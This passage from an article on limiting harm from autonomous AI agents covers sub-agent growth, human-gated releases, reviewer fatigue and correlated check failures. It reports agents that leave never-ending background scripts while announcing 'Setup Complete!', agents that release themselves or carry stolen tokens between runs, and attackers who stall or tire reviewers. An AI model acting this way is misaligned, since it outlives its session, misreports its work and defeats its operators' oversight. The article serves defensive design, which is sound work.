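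Another such weakness in LoopHarness is that it classifies tools as reversible or irreversible by the words in their names, giving priority to verbs that suggest reading. A tool with a misleading name might delete something without adding to the counter.

### Agents that create agents

A chain of runs grows one run at a time, but an agent that creates several sub-agents can start a family that grows much faster. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) separates growth in sub-agents that work only in a sandbox from growth in those that receive authority to take irreversible actions. The sandboxed sub-agents use computing time but can't cause the harm in question if the sandbox holds, so the risk comes from the others.

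Wang's measure, the authority reproduction number, is:

- *R* = average number of sandboxed sub-agents that each authorised agent creates × chance that each one receives authority

Suppose an authorised agent creates three sub-agents on average, and one in five receives authority. Then *R* = 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The first agent leads to an average of 0.6 authorised agents in the next generation, 0.36 in the one after, and so on. The expected total is:

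- 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) = 2.5

This sum is finite only if *R* is below 1. If one sub-agent in three received authority, *R* would be 1, so each generation would be as large on average as the one before and the expected total would be infinite.

Wang also calculated the chance that at least one agent in a family causes a catastrophe. The last column shows the effect of making each agent 500 times safer. Its middle figure comes from Wang's approximation for small risks.

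| *R* | Expected authorised agents | Family's risk if each agent's is 0.5% | Family's risk if each agent's is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | Infinite | 9.68% | About 0.45% |
| 1.4 | Infinite | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When *R* is 1.4, the family has about a 51% chance of never dying out. If it never dies out, some agent will eventually cause harm, however small the risk from each. Safer agents then barely reduce the chance of eventual harm unless the operator also grants authority less often.

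Real families of agents run out of money or time, and their failures may share a cause, whereas the model assumes unlimited growth and independent failures. Wang presents the model as a diagnostic and tested it only with synthetic calculations. Even when *R* is below 1, the expected total isn't a worst-case bound, because a particular family can grow far beyond 2.5 agents.

A worst-case bound needs a fixed limit on the whole family of runs, and product settings don't always provide one. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex allows one level of sub-agents and six open threads by default, and deeper nesting can lead to repeated growth. OpenClaw allows each agent, including nested ones, five active sub-agents by default, so three levels of sub-agents could have 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 active members. These settings limit how many agents are active at once, but not how many an agent can create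 one after another.

Wang would give the whole family a single risk allowance that agents can divide but not copy. If the allowance is 5% and each authorised action has at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the family can take five such actions. The total risk is then at most 5%, even if the failures share a cause.

It is hard to know whether 1% is correct. If half the proposed actions are harmless and half carry a 2% risk, the average is 1%. But if the parent agent requests authority only for the difficult cases, every approved action may carry a 2% risk, and five of them could bring the total to 10%.

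### No next run without a person

With a human-gated next step, the number of runs can't grow unless a person releases each one. Counting the first start as a release:

- total harm ≤ harm of the worst single run × number of releases

If each run can lose at most $20, five releases can lose at most $100. The operator can set this bound without estimating how often the agent fails or how often a checker notices the failure. Each run still needs its own limits, because the release gate can't stop a loop inside a run that has already started.

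The bound for one run also has to allow for what earlier runs leave behind. An agent might save a stolen token in one run and use it in the next, or store a harmful script in pieces that each look harmless. The operator can start every run from a clean copy, or calculate the worst case for a run assuming that earlier runs have prepared for it.

A run may also appear to have ended when it hasn't. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to draw agents into endless loops. One agent handed a monitoring task to two background scripts that would run forever, then announced "Setup Complete!" Another task left behind a scheduled job with no end date. A gate that controls only when the agent starts would not stop these programs. The operator should shut down the run's virtual machine and revoke its credentials before anyone releases the next run.

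The agent must also be unable to release itself. Even without access to the start button, it might start another run by editing a schedule, posting a comment that triggers a workflow, or asking another agent to start one. Any sub-agents it creates should share the current run's limits.

### What the person needs to see

Someone who releases fourteen runs without looking at them faces the same 51% chance of harm as before. The gate then limits only the number of runs. If the person notices a harmful run half the time and stops the chain when they do, the chain will contain two harmful runs on average, by the same arithmetic as the *m*/*δ* term.

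To make a real decision, the person needs to see:

- every write action in the last run, taken from the records of the payment service and repository host
- total spending and total actions since the first release, because small harms can build up over many runs
- requests that the limits refused, and any warnings
- programs, scheduled jobs and credentials that are still active
- changes to the memory or instructions that the next run will read
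- the next run's task, permissions and limits

The agent's own summary can help the person navigate these records, but it can't replace the records, as "Setup Complete!" shows. The example agent's spending records arrive ten minutes late, so someone who decides immediately could miss up to $40 of spending.

A person's release should cover only the run described to them. Under Wang's similar rule for single actions, human approval covers one action with fixed details, and the request must still pass the automatic checks and use up part of the risk allowance. Likewise, releasing a run shouldn't raise its ceilings. If the person doesn't answer, the run shouldn't start. This makes refusal easy, which matters because a reviewer with doubts can still give in to a persistent agent, as apparently happened at Anaconda.

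Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also recommend limiting how many exceptions a person can approve and keeping a record of them. In the purchasing simulation, an authority that could approve up to 50 extra actions in each period restored 93% of the work that would otherwise have stopped after the rush, but it also added $75,000 of exposure. The researchers don't count approved exposure as a breach of the budget, which is reasonable for judging whether the budget works. An operator calculating the worst case has to include it, because approval doesn't reduce the loss.

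### What waiting costs

If each run takes an hour and then waits an average of two hours for release, the agent completes eight runs a day instead of 24. At ten minutes per decision, the person releasing them spends 80 minutes a day on the task. A run that ends at 6 p.m. on Friday may wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. The delay hardly matters if the agent is tidying documentation, but it could be expensive if the agent is repairing a service that customers are using.

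The operator can reduce waiting by releasing several runs together, but one decision that releases five runs allows up to five times the worst harm of a single run before anyone looks again. Making each run longer has a similar effect. Ten small runs have the same total bound as one run with limits ten times as large, but releasing the small runs one at a time gives a person nine chances to stop the work before it is finished.

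An attacker may also want to stall the agent. In one test of LoopHarness, the attacker tried only to trigger the risk score that never falls. No chain under this attack completed all its tasks, because nobody could clear the score in the tested version. Wu, Jia and colleagues warn that a system that halts and asks for help needs someone available to respond. If nobody is on duty at the weekend, one planted message on Friday evening could keep the agent idle until Monday.

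## One agent, with the limits added one at a time

Suppose the operator had set none of the example agent's limits. The agent holds a credential for a payment account containing $5,000, and the payment service doesn't allow overdrafts. The agent can also push and merge in the project's public repository, and its machine has a forgotten file of customers' addresses on it. It still makes at most four paid calls at a time, each lasting at least two minutes.

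### From $5,000 at once to $98 a week

With no limits, the agent can spend the whole $5,000 in one call if the service sells anything at that price. It can merge any code, and users will run that code when they next update. It can publish the addresses, and it can disclose the project's stored secrets by merging a workflow that sends them out.

A per-call ceiling of $2 leaves the maximum loss at $5,000 but slows the spending. At $4 a minute, the account lasts 20 hours and 50 minutes. The delay helps only if somebody checks the account in time, and the DN42 operator took about a day to notice the bill.

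Adding the $50 weekly ceiling keeps spending below $98 a week, or about $196 around a fixed weekly reset. But the agent can keep spending every week without anyone's permission, so it could still empty the account in about a year.

Next, the operator moves the agent's work to a fork. GitHub normally grants pushing and merging together, so suppose for this step that the project blocks the agent's direct pushes but still lets it merge pull requests. The agent now has to open a pull request to put bad code in the main branch, but it can merge that request itself, so the worst case is the same.

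Removing the right to merge protects the code more than any other limit, because a person must now accept each change. The project's stored secrets are also out of reach, unless one of its CI workflows runs outsiders' code with access to them. But maintainers lose more time, since they have to read changes that the agent used to merge itself. The cap of three pull requests per run does little to reduce this work as long as the agent can start unlimited runs.

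Requiring a human to release each next step makes that cap effective, because each release now allows at most three pull requests. It also limits spending, provided the operator ends every run within a week.

The table below is an illustration. Its figures follow from the example agent's settings, not from measurements. Each row keeps the limits above it.

| Limit added | Most money lost | Where changed code can reach | What the agent can disclose | Whose time it can take | What nobody can undo |
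|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 at once | Main branch, then users | Addresses and the project's secrets | Maintainers' and users', mostly for repairs | Disclosure of addresses; effects of code that users have run |
| Per-call ceiling | $5,000 in 21 hours | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Weekly ceiling | Under $98 a week; $5,000 in about a year | No change | No change | No change | No change |
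| Fork | No change | Main branch, through the agent's own pull requests | No change | No change | No change |
| No right to merge | No change | Fork; main only if a person merges | Addresses | Reviewers', without limit | Disclosure of addresses; effects of any bad code a person merges |
| Human-gated next step | Under $98 a release | No change | No change | Reviewers', for three pull requests a release and unlimited comments; the operator's, for each release | No change |

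The weekly and per-release figures assume a ceiling on a rolling seven-day window.

### Which limits can replace one another

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes defences in general as complementary, because each addresses a different failure. Most of the limits in the table fit that description. A spend ceiling, for example, limits the bill but doesn't stop the agent from leaking an address. Some limits, however, can replace others. A prepaid account holding $50, with no automatic top-up, would do the job of both ceilings and lower the maximum spend, since the agent can't spend more than the balance. An operator who withholds all write access to the original repository both confines the agent to its fork and removes its right to merge.

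None of the five limits protects the addresses. Deleting the file would, and the agent would lose nothing it needs for its work.

The operator needs both ceilings, although the per-call ceiling looks almost worthless in the table because it was added first. If the weekly ceiling were added first, it would look worthless instead. Recorded spending starts at zero, so the program would admit the first call, which could cost $5,000 without a per-call ceiling. Adding the per-call ceiling would then cut the week's maximum loss from $5,000 to $98. A fairer way to value a limit is to remove it from the finished set and recalculate the maximum loss. By that measure, each ceiling prevents a loss of just over $4,900 in the first week.

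Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a similar effect among automatic checks on agents' actions. Yang tested a set of fixed rules and four AI judges on 560 actions that a good check should block, then added the rules to four panels of three judges each. The rules caught 22 actions that one panel had missed, but only three for each of the other panels. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but caught nothing that any of the panels had missed. An operator choosing a new check should therefore ask what it catches that the existing ones miss.

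### The final row with one limit failed

If every limit works, one release can cost the operator up to $98, give maintainers three pull requests and any number of comments to read, and make the addresses public. No code enters the main branch unless a person accepts it.

The most important limit on this agent is that it cannot merge. If the weekly ceiling failed, the agent could spend $5,000 in under a day, but the account balance would still cap the loss. If the release rule failed, the agent could keep spending up to $98 a week and sending pull requests. Nothing comparable caps the harm from merged code. If the agent's credential allowed it to merge, a single run could send harmful code to every user and disclose the project's secrets while the bill stayed below $98. A person would still have to release the next run, but the harm might already have happened.

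An operator may not notice that a limit has failed. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes software for limiting agent runs, reports that its developers found such a fault in their own system after proving their results about it. Everything an operator could inspect was correct. The developers say the only way to expose the fault would have been to ask which test fails if someone deletes the code that enforces the limit.

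*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a similar test for systems with several layers of protection. For each control, the tester switches off the layers above it and checks that the control blocks the harmful action alone. The example agent's operator could easily run checks like this. With the maintainers' consent, the operator could try to merge a harmless pull request using the agent's own token. The operator could also set the weekly ceiling to ten cents and check that the program starts refusing calls once the spending records catch up.

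### When two checks guard the same change

Tests and a human reviewer may both check a pull request. This is defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as having several protections so that a system can stay safe even if some fail. The second check adds less protection if it misses the same harmful changes as the first.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 bad changes. The reviewer misses 10 and the tests miss 20. If the failures are independent, the tests miss 20% of the 10 that the reviewer missed, so two bad changes get past both. If they aren't independent, the tests might catch all 10 or miss all 10, so anywhere from 0% to 10% of the bad changes could pass both checks.

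In general, if one check misses a bad change with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*:

- max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ probability that both miss ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

The upper limit holds because a change that passes both checks must pass the stricter one. The lower limit rises above zero only when the checks are so poor that their misses add up to more than the number of changes. If the reviewer missed 60 of the 100 changes and the tests missed 70, the misses would total 130, so at least 30 changes would pass both.

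An operator who knows only the two miss rates has to assume the upper limit. In the original example that is 10%, the same as for the reviewer alone. The tests will probably help, but the miss rates don't guarantee it.

The overlap between two checks' misses varied widely in Yang's measurements. The fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one AI judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. When two AI judges each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if they failed independently. Using judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

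People also make correlated mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

Yang's tests couldn't establish that fixed rules and AI judges fail independently, and their failures overlapped more on examples from another research team. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a field they weren't written for. No attacker adapted to the checks in any of these tests, so the joint miss rates describe ordinary mistakes and don't bound the worst case.

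One of Yang's judges also referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person instead of deciding. The judge missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as caught, and 9.8% if they count as missed. Its value therefore depends heavily on whether a person is available to answer and how well that person decides.

### One credential or one tired person

Limits that depend on the same credential can fail together. Suppose the operator is also a project maintainer and gives the agent a token for their own GitHub account. The agent can use that token to push outside its fork and merge its own changes. If a comment on GitHub starts the next run, the agent can also post that comment and release itself. The last three limits in the table then fail at once. A separate account for the agent and a release control it can't reach would prevent this.

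One person may also merge the code, raise the spending ceiling and release the next run. Suppose this person is exhausted one evening in twenty and then approves everything. On other evenings, they wrongly approve 5% of bad requests. Overall, they approve about 10% of bad requests. If their decisions on three bad requests were independent, they would approve all three about once in a thousand times. When they make all three decisions on the same evening, they approve all three about once in twenty times.

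Asking that person to check more actions may let more dangerous ones through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes at first but becomes less reliable after a set number of decisions. With that number set at 25, referring every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while referring 64% of actions let through 42%.

An attacker can tire the reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hid one harmful action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it referred 26%. Turan assumed how fatigue develops and didn't test people, so the exact figures mean little. But the effect is plausible, and it is a good reason to keep harmless requests away from whoever approves the dangerous ones.

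Dividing the decisions between people also helps. If the operator releases the runs and somebody else merges the code, one person's lapse in judgment can't defeat both limits. The two may still make the same mistake if both rely on the agent's explanation.

### Permission tiers for agents that manage servers

Podala Narasimha's design is for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. The design sorts the agent's actions into four tiers, with different rules for development, for staging (where a team tests changes) and for production:

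| Tier | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: open a pull request or do a trial run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges |
| Act: change something | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to a person | Needs approval |
| Destructive: delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

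With all its limits in place, the example agent can only propose code, so its pull requests fit the second tier. The tiers are easy to apply because an operator can place an action in one without estimating its cost. But they don't set amounts, so they can't replace a spend ceiling. Podala Narasimha adds budgets for spending and for the number of changes in a given period, along with a circuit breaker that stops the agent and calls a person if its repairs keep failing or the system keeps refusing its requests. The example agent has no circuit breaker, so a run that has gone wrong can continue until it reaches a ceiling.

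The design is also much stricter about disclosure. The agent can read data automatically, but separate programs hold the passwords and the network blocks connections to unapproved sites, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows. These rules wouldn't stop the example agent from putting the addresses in a pull request. Podala Narasimha notes that data can also leave through the agent's connection to its model provider, which has to stay open.

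Two programs enforce some of the rules, so that a rule still applies if one program fails. For example, both the program that handles the agent's requests and Kubernetes reject any request to reduce a service to zero copies. This protects against a fault in either program, but not against a gap in the rule, which doesn't forbid cutting a busy service from 50 copies to one. In production, that request would go to a person for approval, so the outcome would depend on that person's judgement.

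Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how many attacks the design stops or how much it slows an agent. The tiers are a sensible starting point, but their effectiveness has not been established.

### The cost in delay and lost work

The ceilings have little downside unless the agent has useful work that would exceed them. It can't make a single $3 call, however valuable, and it may have to stop halfway through a week. Working in a fork has almost no downside. The merge gate and the human-gated next step have a larger one because they take people's time.

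Suppose a maintainer takes 15 minutes to review each pull request and values that time at $60 an hour. Reviewing three pull requests then costs $45 a run. If the operator releases five runs a week, reviewing costs $225, more than twice the most the agent can spend that week. The operator doesn't pay this cost if the maintainers are volunteers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones. The share of all pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written reviewer comment fell from 39%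 to 21%. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, although many faults don't lead to a reversal.

Agents' pull requests don't always take longer to merge. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in a sample of GitHub projects, the median agent pull request merged sooner than the median human one in every month studied. Fewer of the agents' requests received a review, which may explain part of the difference. He and colleagues also compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. A project can reduce the delay by reviewing less, but that weakens the limit.

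Reviewers already seem to be paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research and development, human reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the others. The decline on the others means AI-written code can't be the whole explanation. Reviewing an agent's code properly may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

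Limits can also save time, because an operator who trusts them doesn't have to approve as many of the agent's actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Codex command-line tool can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox bounds the damage. The paper also notes that tighter containment makes an agent less capable, and recommends the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job.

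Podala Narasimha suggests starting an agent in production with permission only to observe and propose, then allowing more kinds of action as evidence accumulates. This is a reasonable way to reduce delay, but a good record is evidence about expected harm rather than the worst case. If the operator lets the example agent merge again after a year of sound pull requests, its worst case again includes unreviewed harmful code in the main branch.
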